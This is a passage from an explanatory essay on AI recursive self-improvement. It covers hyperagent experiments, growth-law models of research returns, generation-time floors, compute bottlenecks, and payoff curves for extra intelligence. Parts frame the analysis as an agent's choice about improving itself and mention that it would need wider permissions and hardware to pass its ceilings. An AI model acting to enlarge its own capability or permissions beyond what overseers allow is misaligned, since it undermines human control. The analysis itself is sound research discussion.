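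In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the improver, the part of an agent that proposes changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine had used a fixed, handwritten procedure to turn test results into instructions for the next change. A hyperagent puts the improver and the part that does the task into one program, and can edit both. On the task of predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper, the median score of the best agents rose from zero to 0.71. When the researchers froze the improver, the median stayed at zero, so the original improver seems to have been below the threshold for that task.

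They then measured the ability to improve agents separately from the ability to do a task. They gave an improver 50 attempts to produce a better agent for grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, without letting it change itself. The original improver achieved a median gain of 0.0. Improvers that had developed on paper review and robotics, without seeing the grading task, achieved 0.63. Transferring only the improver gave a gain of 0.62, while transferring only the part that does the tasks gave 0.10. The successful improvers had built a record of past scores and a memory for lessons and plans.

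This is the best direct evidence so far of an AI system producing a better improver, but the size of the gain is misleading. The original grading agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so some of the improvement would come from fixing the format. The advantage also shrank with time. When hyperagents could edit everything and had 200 attempts, those that began with an experienced improver reached 0.64 and those that began from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that could easily be chance. Experience sped up improvement without clearly raising the level it reached. The model, tasks and tests were fixed, and Zhang and colleagues do not claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement.

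### Training the next model

Better weights have to come from training, which takes far more computation than editing a scaffold. Conitzer, working as an ordinary user, asked an AI system to train as large a language model as it could from scratch, without telling it how. It produced a small working model on its own. When he asked it to improve the model, it tried and evaluated a range of changes, apparently with some success. The new model was still far weaker than the system that built it. Conitzer attributes this largely to scale, since an ordinary user gets very little computing power. His trial shows that an AI can carry out many of the steps of building a model, but not whether the same system, with a company's hardware, would build a better model than itself.

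AI companies already use AI to help build the next generation of models. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) think it plausible that models that reason at length are already creating or selecting better training data for their successors. Sunehag adds that current models help people write code and prepare training tasks, while the choice of which results to keep depends partly on human direction, testing and review.

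This contribution is hard to measure. Sunehag cites a figure from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. GitHub counted 7.38 billion commits, or saved changes, in September 2026, over five times the figure for the year before. Coding agents helped write many of them, and some of that code becomes training data for later models. But a count of commits doesn't show who chose the work or what each change was worth, so it is a poor measure of how much AI research AI now does.

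Conitzer thinks AI already handles enough of the steps in building new models to speed up the work a great deal, while people do the rest. He finds less direct evidence that an AI could design and build a much more capable successor alone. Outsiders depend largely on what people in and around the AI companies tell them, and he advises some scepticism about those accounts, but not too much.

Coming up with new ideas may not be the main obstacle to building a smarter agent. Conitzer has seen an AI produce a new idea in mechanism design, a branch of economic theory, and he notes that researchers sometimes find good ideas just by trying many things. An agent could do the same, but only if it has an easy and reliable way to tell good ideas from bad ones.

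Experiments have shown that an agent can improve its own tools and prompts, with gains that carry over to new tasks and other models. AI systems also help people train new models, but no AI in these studies, working alone, trained a model more capable than itself. The hyperagents produced successors that were better at making improvements, but only over a limited range and with the same underlying model, and they have not yet done so in a sequence that keeps going. An agent allowed to change only its own scaffold can expect a real gain from improving it, though probably only up to a ceiling. To get past that ceiling, it would need a better model, which at present takes a great deal of hardware and human help as well as wider permissions.

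## When gains compound and when they run out

An agent that has made itself smarter is better able to find the next improvement, but the next improvement is usually harder to find. If the extra ability outweighs the extra difficulty, progress speeds up. Otherwise, each year of effort produces a smaller gain than the year before.

In a toy model from Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a fixed set of computers runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers the software is twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling of efficiency takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two researchers need three months for the first of these and four researchers need four and a half months for the second, so progress slows even though the workforce grows. Now suppose the second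 doubling takes only three papers and the third takes 4.5. The first three doublings then take 2 months, 1.5 months and just over 1 month, and if the pattern continues, efficiency in the model becomes infinite after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both versions, but progress speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last.

### The growth law

Economists describe this contest with a formula that goes back to a 1995 growth model by Charles Jones. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to the efficiency of AI algorithms, and it works the same way for capability. Let R be research input, meaning the number of researchers and how much each can do. Capability then grows at the rate

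g = R^λ × A^(−β)

up to a constant that sets the units. The exponent λ measures how well extra research adds up. At λ = 1, twice the research gives twice the growth. At λ = 0.7 it gives only 62 per cent more, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 1, the same team produces half the growth rate once capability has doubled.

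As long as people do the research, research input R doesn't depend on capability A, and capability can keep growing at a steady rate only if research input keeps growing too. Capability then grows λ/β times as fast as the input.

Now let AI do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Research input rises in step with capability, so A can stand in for R:

g = A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of capability takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before, so growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller. The ratio r = λ/β is called research returns. When λ = 1, r is also the number of times capability doubles for each doubling of all the research done so far, which is how Forethought defines r.

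The table compares three values of r, with λ = 1, a starting capability of 1 and a first doubling that takes a year.

| r | β | Years for each doubling | Capability after 3 years | Capability after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1, 0.71, 0.5, 0.35 … | 68 | the model breaks down at 3.4 years |
| 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 … | 8 | 1,024 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1, 2, 4, 8 … | 4 | 11 |

At r = 2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into 3.4 years, ending at a point mathematicians call a singularity. At r = 1, every doubling takes a year, so the proportional growth rate stays constant. At r = 0.5, capability rises by the same amount each year. Its proportional growth rate therefore falls towards zero, and an agent that compares improvement with work will eventually do better to work.

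Whether r is just above or just below 1 makes little difference at first. With β = 0.9, r is about 1.1 and each doubling takes 93 per cent as long as the last. If the first doubling takes a year, the first ten take seven and a half years instead of ten. Growth can also be fast for a while when r is below 1. Forethought considers a case in which the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so capability still rises about thirtyfold in under a year. If r is 3 instead, the four doublings after the first month take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

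### Does a smarter designer design better in proportion?

David Chalmers stated the case for acceleration precisely in his 2010 paper *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*. His proportionality thesis is that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each system is 10 per cent more intelligent than its maker, intelligence doubles in a little over seven generations. If the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, intelligence levels off about 21 per cent above where it began.

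The thesis is less helpful than it looks because "ability to design" can mean two things. If it means the amount of design work a system can do, the thesis implies only that R is proportional to A, and β may still be large enough to slow growth. If it means the quality of the successor, the thesis assumes that growth won't slow, which is the point in dispute.

In his 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked what return an agent gets when it spends cognitive work on producing more cognitive ability. Part of his evidence is human evolution. Natural selection kept working on our ancestors in much the same way, and in a few million years it turned apes into a species that does science, so the later steps do not seem to have been sharply harder than the earlier ones. This is some evidence for a low β, but it has no bearing on λ, because the improved brains did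 not design the next ones.

The computer scientist Ed Felten argued for the opposite expectation in a 2018 post for Princeton CITP, the university's centre for information technology policy. Over more than 30 years, the computing power behind chess programs grew exponentially, and their algorithms improved at a similar pace. Yet their Elo ratings, the usual measure of playing strength, rose in nearly a straight line. Designing machines might be like playing chess. In that case the speed of improvement would depend only on the logarithm of intelligence:

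dI/dt = log I

A machine at I = 10,000 would improve only four times as fast as a machine at I = 10. Intelligence at time T would grow like T log T, barely faster than a straight line and close to the case of r = 0.5 in the table. Felten, who had studied computational complexity theory, found it very plausible that machine design behaves like this, though he did not claim to know that it does. He thought anyone predicting an explosion had to explain why machine design would not behave this way.

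The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out a weakness in Felten's chess example, which is that Elo ratings are already logarithmic. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should win 64 per cent of the time, which is odds of about 1.8 to 1, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.8 again. Steady gains in Elo are therefore exponential gains in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. If Felten's intelligence scale were like Elo, growth of T log T on that scale would mean odds that grow roughly like T^T, which is faster than exponential. The chess record therefore can't settle the matter without a choice of scale. The growth law depends on how much research a system gets done, which neither Elo ratings nor winning odds measure.

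David Thorstad collected several objections in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. Ideas get harder to find, a single slow step can hold up a whole process, physical limits exist, and exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance. He concluded that a claim this large needs much stronger evidence than its defenders have offered.

The claim can hold even if ideas get harder to find, because refuting it requires β to be larger than λ, not just above zero. Computer chips are a standard example of a field where each advance takes more research than the last, yet Forethought cites an estimate by Tom Davidson that the price of computing power has halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending, or five times for the chips used in AI. He thinks these figures may be somewhat high, but they are well above 1. At the physical limits,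 where no improvement remains, r must fall to zero. Forethought sees no good reason to expect those limits to lie just above human ability, since people are presumably the first animals clever enough for science, not the cleverest possible. Ord adds that hardly anyone who models an explosion expects capability to become infinite. A formula that describes growth well over several orders of magnitude is useful even if it fails after that.

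Thorstad's point about slow steps is harder to answer. The growth law treats research as a single, smoothly rising quantity, but real research has parts that greater intelligence may not speed up.

### The time it takes to go round the loop

AI systems improve in steps. A person or an AI has to design, train and deploy each successor before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. He compares it to the delay in audio feedback when a microphone stands 30 metres from a loudspeaker. The howl gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound has to cross the gap before it can be amplified again. Steps that short hardly matter, but training a large model takes months.

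If each generation takes a fixed amount of time, capability cannot become infinite in finite time, however large each step is. Suppose capability starts at 2 and a new generation squares it each year. It goes to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, and after ten years it has more than 300 digits. This growth is far faster than exponential, but capability is still finite in every year. Economists' equations hide this distinction because they treat improvement as continuous, and in their models faster-than-exponential growth nearly always ends in a singularity.

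According to Ord, a singularity requires capability to keep rising without a ceiling and generation times to shrink so fast that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period. Very large gains per generation cannot make up for generation times that shrink too slowly. Times of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink too slowly because their sum is infinite. Times that halve with each generation shrink fast enough, as in an example Ord takes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who imagined AI researchers running on the chips they design. If the first doubling of chip speed takes two years, the researchers then think twice as fast and need one year for the next doubling, then six months for the one after, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

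In practice, generation times probably can't fall below some minimum. Ord's examples range from seconds for a change to a scaffold, to months for a better method of initial training, to decades for a new way of making chips. The fastest loops change only a small part of the system, so they are likely to run out of improvements unless the slower ones keep up.

A floor on the time each generation takes eventually stops growth from speeding up. Suppose each generation doubles capability, the first takes a year, each takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, and none can take less than three months. Growth speeds up for nearly eight years. After that, capability doubles every three months, or rises sixteenfold a year, until something else stops it. Ord expects a similar sequence: exponential growth at human speed, a period of acceleration, exponential growth at machine speed, and finally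 a plateau. An agent with a cap on its means may reach the floor early. If its overseers allow one new version a quarter, for instance, greater intelligence won't let it produce new versions any faster.

Ord's analysis also implies that no measurement over a short period can confirm an explosion or rule one out, because the outcome depends on the whole future path. If monthly growth went from 10 to 20 to 30 per cent, capability would be growing faster than exponentially but need not be heading for a singularity. He suggests that AI companies report their generation times, because if the minimum kept falling, that would be a reason to expect more acceleration than he does. He avoids calling slower kinds of growth safe, since a loop that only multiplied the pace of progress by ten would still put a decade of development into each year.

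### Computing power and training time

Researchers need computers to test ideas as well as ideas to test. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its 2024 research computing for experiments and only 10 per cent for the final training of its models. If AI supplies unlimited thinking but the stock of computers stays fixed, experiments may become the scarce input. Write research input as

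R = A^a × E^(1−a)

where E is the quantity of experiments and *a* is the weight of thinking in research. With E fixed, the growth rate becomes A^(aλ−β), and growth speeds up only if r is above 1/a. When thinking and experiments matter equally, *a* is 0.5 and r has to be above 2.

Forethought mainly answers that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If efficiency gains let the same computers run proportionally more tests, E grows with A and the threshold returns to 1. Researchers can also learn from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computing power. Better reasoning should also help researchers choose better tests and make fewer bugs.

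These savings are smaller if the important discoveries appear only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others which finds that algorithms for initial training have improved by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 at the largest scale. Past researchers may have been picking the easiest ideas at each new size of computer, which isn't possible when hardware is fixed. In an extreme version of this account, capability stops rising once algorithms have caught up with the scale of the computers that run them. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well thinking can replace experiments, but their results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues propose that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers,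 twice the computers, or both.

A shortage can also come from the software itself. Suppose training has two stages that each take half of the computation, and AI is good at improving only one. Even if that stage eventually needs no computation, training as a whole is only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect such imbalances to cause growth spurts, in which progress speeds up for a time and then stalls until AI can help with the other part.

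Long training runs slow the loop by keeping the time between generations long. Forethought thinks this would delay an explosion without preventing it, because developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, they could make runs a third as long and use the remaining factor of ten to train a better model. Repeating this might eventually bring training time close to zero. Ord shows that runs would have to keep getting shorter quickly for an explosion to happen, and he expects them to reach a floor. The disagreement matters less for anyone worried about the next few years, since a few rounds of shorter training could speed up progress a great deal before any floor was reached.

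### Running out of changes, and growing too flexible

An agent that can make only a fixed set of changes will run out of good ones. Bobadilla-Suarez proves a version of this for an agent that keeps revising its work. If a score can't go above 1 and every round raises it, the gains can't add up to more than the gap between the starting score and 1. An agent that starts at 0.2 can gain 0.05 at most 16 times, so the later gains have to shrink towards zero. An agent can avoid running out only by extending the set of changes it can reach, for example by writing a tool that lets it test repairs it could not check before. Even then its progress may level off, because the new changes may each be worth less than the old ones.

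The proof assumes that the measure of performance has a maximum. A test score has one, so it must level off however capable the agent becomes, but the amount of work an agent can do per day does not. The observational evidence comes from 401 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents, where the amount of changed code fell steadily from one saved version to the next. But the same pattern appears in 9,395 sessions from before AI tools, so it may reflect how programming projects go rather than a limit on the agents. The evidence would be stronger if someone kept the model fixed, added tools one at a time, and found that the gains still ran out.

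Too much freedom to change can also be harmful. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, consider an agent that learns to sort numbers into two classes by fitting a curve. It may use a more complex curve whenever that fits its examples better. A polynomial of degree 9 has ten adjustable coefficients and can sort any ten different numbers in any way, even at random, so a perfect fit to ten examples gives no assurance that the agent will sort an eleventh correctly. Each extra degree looked like an improvement, but together they left the agent unable to tell a real pattern from noise.

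The standard measure of this flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of rules can sort in every possible way. Wang, Dorchen and Jin prove that a self-modifying agent keeps a general guarantee that it can learn if and only if the VC dimension of everything it could turn itself into has a finite limit. Under their rule for staying within the limit, the agent accepts a change only if it reduces error on separate test data by a set margin and keeps the agent inside a family of bounded flexibility, which it has to fix in advance. The bound can rise when the agent gets more data. The margin also limits the number of changes. If the agent's error rate is 30 per cent, the best it could reach is 10 per cent, and each change has to remove at least 2 points, it can make no more than ten changes.

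The theorem concerns guarantees that hold for every possible source of data. Learning can still succeed without such a guarantee, and large neural networks often generalise well even though they are flexible enough to memorise their training data. The theorem also assumes that the source of the data doesn't change. Still, it gives an agent that can't get more data a reason of its own to limit its flexibility. Becoming more flexible may make the agent worse at its job, even though every step appeared to help.

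### Estimates of research returns

Under steady growth, capability grows λ/β times as fast as research input, so anyone who can measure both growth rates can estimate r before AI takes over the research. Forethought collected such estimates, most of them from Epoch AI, which measured input by the number of researchers in a field.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
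| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition, 2012–2022 | 1.4 |
| Data efficiency of game-playing AI | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The figure for image recognition is the most relevant to modern AI, and its 90 per cent range is 0.8 to 2.4. The figure for algorithms in general is the roughest. It is a typical improvement of 28 per cent a year divided by growth of about 7 per cent a year in the number of programmers and computer science graduates.

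Forethought then adjusted the estimate twice, using its own judgement. It first raised the estimate to between 1 and 4, because efficiency figures leave out new abilities and improvements made after the initial training. It then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for a fixed stock of computers. The final range includes 1, so the data do not show whether progress would speed up or slow down. The adjustments are also as large as the differences between the fields. Forethought concluded that an explosion was at least fairly likely if the hardware stayed the same and nobody intervened, which goes only slightly beyond what the range supports.

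Cunningham and colleagues use more recent growth rates and get an r of exactly 1, because they assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year. But published estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. If research effort still triples, a 2.5-fold yearly gain in efficiency would make r about 0.8, and a tenfold gain, the highest estimate they list, would make it 2.1. Better records of how much computing power companies have used to train models since 2024 would narrow this range more than any new theory.

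### Is the loop sustaining itself now?

AI does only part of the research at present, so a high r leads to acceleration only if better models also add enough to the research effort. Cunningham and colleagues call acceleration self-sustaining if AI can keep speeding up its own progress without any growth in people or computing power. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score based on many tests. On past trends, tripling the efficiency of algorithms adds about seven points. If r is 1, research effort has to triple for efficiency to triple again, so those seven points must triple research effort, which is roughly 15 per cent more for each point.

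They estimate the actual figure at about 9 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Anthropic's staff have reported that AI makes them about four times as productive, which works out at 9 per cent a point over those 16 points. Reaching the threshold would take a roughly tenfold gain over the same range. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2 to 4 per cent a point.

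Both inputs to this comparison are weak. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because people judged their own productivity and finishing tasks faster does not speed up research by the same factor when experiments still take time. The threshold might also be too high. If r were 2.1 instead of 1, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, below the estimate of 9. The conclusion that the loop is not yet self-sustaining therefore depends heavily on the slower estimates of progress in algorithms.

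The 9 per cent is also an average over more than a year, and the value of each point was probably rising during that time. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They would revise their view if a randomised trial showed how much research a better model adds, or if companies published what they spend on people, experiments and AI labour.

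Their calculation leaves out the revenue and investment that a more capable model attracts, which can buy more computers and data for the next model. Together, this economic loop and the software loop can speed up progress even when neither could alone. The economic loop is slower, because someone has to build chips and power stations. An agent with a cap on its computing power has only the software loop, so the growth of the AI industry is a poor guide to what that agent could achieve on its own.

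### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, expects friction to make AI progress look more linear than exponential in retrospect. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he agrees that models have become central to building their successors. But AI is good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test set, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. He recalls that automatic methods for designing models caused excitement during his doctorate but never changed how he worked.

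He also doubts that thousands of agents can work usefully on one problem. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, and some people can manage 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Agents built on similar models also tend to propose similar solutions. In the growth law, this means λ is well below 1. Lambert illustrates the limit with Amdahl's law, from computer engineering. If agents could do 90 per cent of a project instantly and the other 10 per cent took as long as before, the project would take a tenth as long, and adding more agents would not shorten it further. Finally, people in each company decide which projects get the computers, and he does not expect them to let an AI use billions of dollars' worth unsupervised.

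Lambert argues from experience rather than measurements, and some of the limits he describes may be temporary. For example, agents might learn to set tasks for one another, and then the number of tasks a person can think of would matter less. He expects AI to automate engineering and routine experiments but doubts that it will find the next new approach to building AI. If AI agents made such a discovery, it would be strong evidence against his view. Slower growth in an index score would not strongly support his view unless he said which scale he meant, because a straight line on the Epoch index already corresponds to exponential growth in the computing power and algorithmic efficiency behind the models.

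## What extra intelligence is worth

An agent improves itself to better achieve its goal, so extra capability matters to it only as far as it improves results. A lawyer who learns to draft twice as many arguments a day won't win twice as many cases, because she would have won some of them anyway and would lose others however many arguments she drafted. An agent's payoff curve describes how much more of its goal it achieves as its capability rises. Felten's logarithm described how slowly capability might grow, but a flat payoff curve can limit results even if capability grows very fast.

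Take the agent whose capability after s years of improvement is A = e^(0.5s), and suppose it produces results at a yearly rate of 1 + ln A. The logarithm undoes the exponential:

1 + ln A = 1 + 0.5s

After ten years of improvement, the agent's capability has risen 148-fold, but its rate of results has risen only sixfold. The agent should therefore plan as if its capability grew by the same amount each year. This removes the paradox of endless delay and, with a ten-year deadline, cuts the time spent on improvement from eight years to four.

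The steepness of the curve, ε, is the percentage by which results rise when capability rises by 1 per cent. Results then grow at a rate of ε × g, and under a deadline the agent should stop improving when

ε × g = 1 / (years left)

If results are proportional to capability, ε is always 1. On the logarithmic curve, ε starts at 1 and falls to 1/3 by the fourth year.

### Goals with a ceiling

A child can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, and no amount of further intelligence would improve that child's results against another perfect player. Chess is far from solved, but it also has a ceiling if the opponent stays the same. Under the Elo system, a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score, counting a draw as half a win, of

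1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

| Rating lead | Expected points from 100 games |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 |
| 200 | 76 |
| 400 | 91 |
| 800 | 99 |

The first 200 points of rating lead add 26 points per hundred games, the next 200 add 15, and the 400 after that add only 8. Any further lead can add at most one more point.

Suppose a program has ten years in which it can play 100 games a year against this opponent, and each year of study adds 200 rating points. If it plays from the start, it can expect a total score of 500. Studying for one year first raises this to 684, and studying for two raises it to 727, but studying for three raises it only to 679. The program should stop studying after about two years, even though each further year would more than triple its odds of winning a game.

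However, an agent with a good record can still have room to improve. El País' *¿El último invento del ser humano?* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. In 2023, researchers showed that an amateur with modest computing knowledge could reliably beat the best programs by steering them into unusual positions. A program that expects such opponents has more to gain from improvement than its past results suggest.

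### Thresholds and contests

For some goals, improvement gives an agent no benefit until it is capable enough to succeed. An agent that wants to read an encrypted file, for example, gains nothing from almost breaking the code. If breaking it takes a capability of 20, an agent with g = 0.5 needs six years to get there. With a ten-year deadline, it has a strong reason to improve for six years and little reason to continue afterwards. With a five-year deadline, it could reach only about 12, so improvement would be pointless.

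An agent usually doesn't know where the threshold is. Suppose it thinks the required capability is between 1 and 1,000 times what it has now, and that each doubling in that range is equally likely to be the one that succeeds. Since 1,000 is about ten doublings, each doubling adds about 10 percentage points to its chance of success, so its expected payoff grows with the logarithm of its capability. The same is true of an agent with a long list of problems whose difficulties are spread evenly across those doublings, because each doubling lets it solve about another tenth of them. A logarithmic curve is therefore a plausible description of much research.

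In a patent race, by contrast, results depend on how an agent compares with its rivals. A simple model gives the agent an expected share of the prize equal to

A^k / (A^k + B^k)

where B is the rival's capability and k measures how decisive a lead is. With k = 10, equal rivals can expect half each. A lead of 10 per cent raises the agent's share to 72 per cent, and an agent twice as capable as its rival gets 99.9 per cent. Near equality, ε is about 5, so a small improvement is worth five times as much as it would be if results were proportional to capability. Far ahead of the rival, the curve is almost flat.

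This formula has the same form as the Elo formula. The two examples differ mainly in where the agent starts. A chess program rated 800 points above its only opponent has almost nothing to gain from improving, but the same program in a tournament against its equals, with one large prize, has a great deal to gain from the next 50 points.

### Intelligence saturation

A batter with an infinitely good brain would still miss some balls, because arms can move only so fast. Kording, in *Intelligence saturation*, uses this example to explain why intelligence becomes less valuable as an agent gets more of it. He is a neuroscientist, and he developed the idea into an economic model with the labour economist Ioana Marinescu. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, write the output of an economy as

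Y = [τ × P^ρ + (1 − τ) × I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

P is the output of physical work, and I is the output of intelligence work, meaning anything that people or machines can do remotely. Surgery and classroom teaching take a lot of thought but count as physical because someone has to be in the room. The weight τ measures how important the physical part is, and the exponent ρ measures how easily one part can replace the other. The two parts are complements if ρ is below zero and substitutes if it is above zero.

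Each part has its own formula that combines labour and capital. In the intelligence part, AI can readily replace people. Once it has replaced all of them,

I = K^θ

where K is the amount of AI capital, roughly the effective computing power, and a θ below 1 allows for diminishing returns. Kording and Marinescu estimate that the price of having AI do a given task halves about every six months, while the capital used in the US economy has grown by about 3 per cent a year. They therefore ask what happens when AI becomes abundant and physical inputs hardly change.

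If ρ is negative, I^ρ shrinks towards zero as I grows, and output approaches a ceiling of τ^(1/ρ) × P. Imagine a workshop with one lathe and a designer who keeps getting smarter. With P = 1, τ = 0.5 and ρ = −1, the formula becomes

Y = 2I / (1 + I)

The workshop makes 1 unit a day when I = 1, 1.33 when I = 2, 1.82 when I = 10 and 1.98 when I = 100. Better designs waste less metal and time, but output can never more than double, because the lathe has a maximum cutting speed. An agent in the designer's position, with g = 0.5 and a ten-year deadline, should improve for just over two years before it starts producing. It will then produce 11.7 units, compared with 10 if it had started at once.

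In the model, extra AI eventually adds almost nothing to the whole economy's output if the physical part stays fixed. In the main simulation, wages rise as AI takes over intelligence work and then fall as displaced workers crowd into physical jobs. In a version where AI capital also doubles every six months, wages rise and level off. None of these results follow if intelligence can replace physical inputs easily enough. The next table shows output for three values of ρ, with τ = 0.5 and P = 1.

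| I | ρ = −1 | ρ = −0.1 | ρ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 7.7 | 19 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 36 | 915 |
| Ceiling | 2 | 1,024 | none |

At ρ = −0.1 output saturates, but the ceiling is so high that an agent might never notice it. Kording and Marinescu use a ρ of about −0.67. Nobody has measured this number directly, so they borrowed an estimate of how easily capital and labour replace each other in American manufacturing. They chose a τ of 0.2 for illustration. If both parts start at 1, those values put the ceiling at 11 times the starting output, which would still allow very large economic growth from AI.

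Their other evidence is mixed. They note that cognitive ability declines slightly as pay rises among the top 3 per cent of earners, and that children with very high IQs in a long-running American study did well but not spectacularly. Two children whose scores were too low for that study later won Nobel Prizes. But pay is a poor measure of achievement, and the whole range of human ability may be narrow compared with what machines can reach. They also cite a Danish study from early 2025 in which chatbots saved workers about 3 per cent of their time, but AI systems have improved a great deal since then.

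The most important assumption is that the lathe is fixed, since an agent that can earn money can buy another. A reader of Kording's article objected that robots may be held back mainly by poor software, in which case smarter AI would speed up physical work too. Kording and Marinescu's paper allows for this by redefining the slow part as whatever work machines still can't do cheaply. Output then saturates only while some of that work remains.

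The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, shows how large the physical part can be. According to News India Times' *The AI Folks Don't Seem to Understand Intelligence*, the historian Alex Wellerstein calculated that the laboratory at Los Alamos, with its famous physicists, took 4 per cent of the budget, while the plants that produced uranium and plutonium took 80 per cent. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory, told Congress that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb", but also that there would have been no bomb without them. The budget shares therefore don't measure what the scientists' intelligence was worth, though they do show that better physicists would still have had to wait for the uranium.

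### Chollet's conjecture

François Chollet, an AI researcher known for his tests of machine intelligence, suggested in 2026 that intelligence might be close to a limit. "Intelligence is a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound," he wrote in a post that Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* quotes and criticises. On this view, becoming more intelligent is like making a ball rounder, and once the ball is nearly round, further work hardly changes it.

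The conjecture depends on defining intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns experience into new skills, as Chollet (2019) does in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argued that AI research needs a definition that allows comparisons between machines and people. This efficiency must have a limit, because no learner can get more out of data than the data contain. For example, if a coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, someone who guesses heads on 70 per cent of the tosses will be right 58 per cent of the time. Always guessing heads raises this to 70 per cent, which is the best any mind can do without more information about each toss.

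It is much harder to show that people are already near the limit. Towell mentions that humans scored about 85 per cent on ARC, Chollet's best-known test, while AI systems with far more data did worse. But by July 2026 ARC Prize, which runs the test, had verified a score of 97.5 per cent on the test's first version for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The scores no longer support Chollet's view, though they don't refute it either, because the AI systems may still learn less from each example than people do.

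Even if people are near the limit, small gains in intelligence may be valuable because they can let an agent carry out much longer plans. A plan of 100 steps succeeds 37 per cent of the time if each step has a 99 per cent chance of going right. At 99.9 per cent a step, it succeeds 90 per cent of the time.

Towell himself objects that a mind can be near the best possible for one kind of problem and poor at another. People can keep only about seven things in mind at once, which suits problems they can break into small parts. Chollet grants that machines will have better memory and greater speed, but says people can get most of those benefits from external tools. Towell replies that a notebook can store 500 variables without helping anyone see how all 500 interact. He gives the example of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, whose thousands of parts affect one another.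 Biologists with supercomputers had failed for decades to predict these shapes.

Towell also appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, that no method is best across all possible problems. This doesn't help much, because the theorem covers every conceivable problem, including pure noise, and real problems have more structure. AlphaFold is better evidence, though it doesn't contradict Chollet's claim about learning efficiency, since a program can learn slowly from a lot of data and still do what no person can. But an agent choosing whether to improve cares about what it will be able to do, so Towell's measure is the relevant one for that choice.

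Copying is another way round Chollet's limit. A company can run a million copies of a model, which it can't do with its best scientist. Copies might watch every machine in a factory at once, or find patterns too complicated for a person to put into words. Naam finds in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that parallel agents solve many problems faster, but that their gains on harder problems often shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. He warns that he has fewer experiments to go on than he would like. The economics writer Noah Smith, who republished the essay, finds the argument interesting but doubts how much it matters while the models keep improving. Copies may be all an agent needs if it has many moderately hard tasks, but an agent stuck on one very hard problem has more reason to want a smarter successor.

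### Humans and other animals

The most familiar argument that extra intelligence brings large returns comes from comparing humans with chimpanzees. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same structure, yet humans decide whether chimpanzees keep their forests. If a modest difference in brains can matter that much, another such difference might matter just as much.

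But the comparison mixes the effect of the brain with the effects of everything people have built since they acquired it. Humans with brains like ours lived for most of their history in small bands with stone tools, and someone left alone in a forest today would not dominate it. Crivello, in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, quotes Chollet's earlier view that civilisation is the system that has been improving itself, at a roughly linear pace. Crivello thinks civilisation's growth has already been exponential. On either view, much of the benefit came from people learning from one another over thousands of generations.

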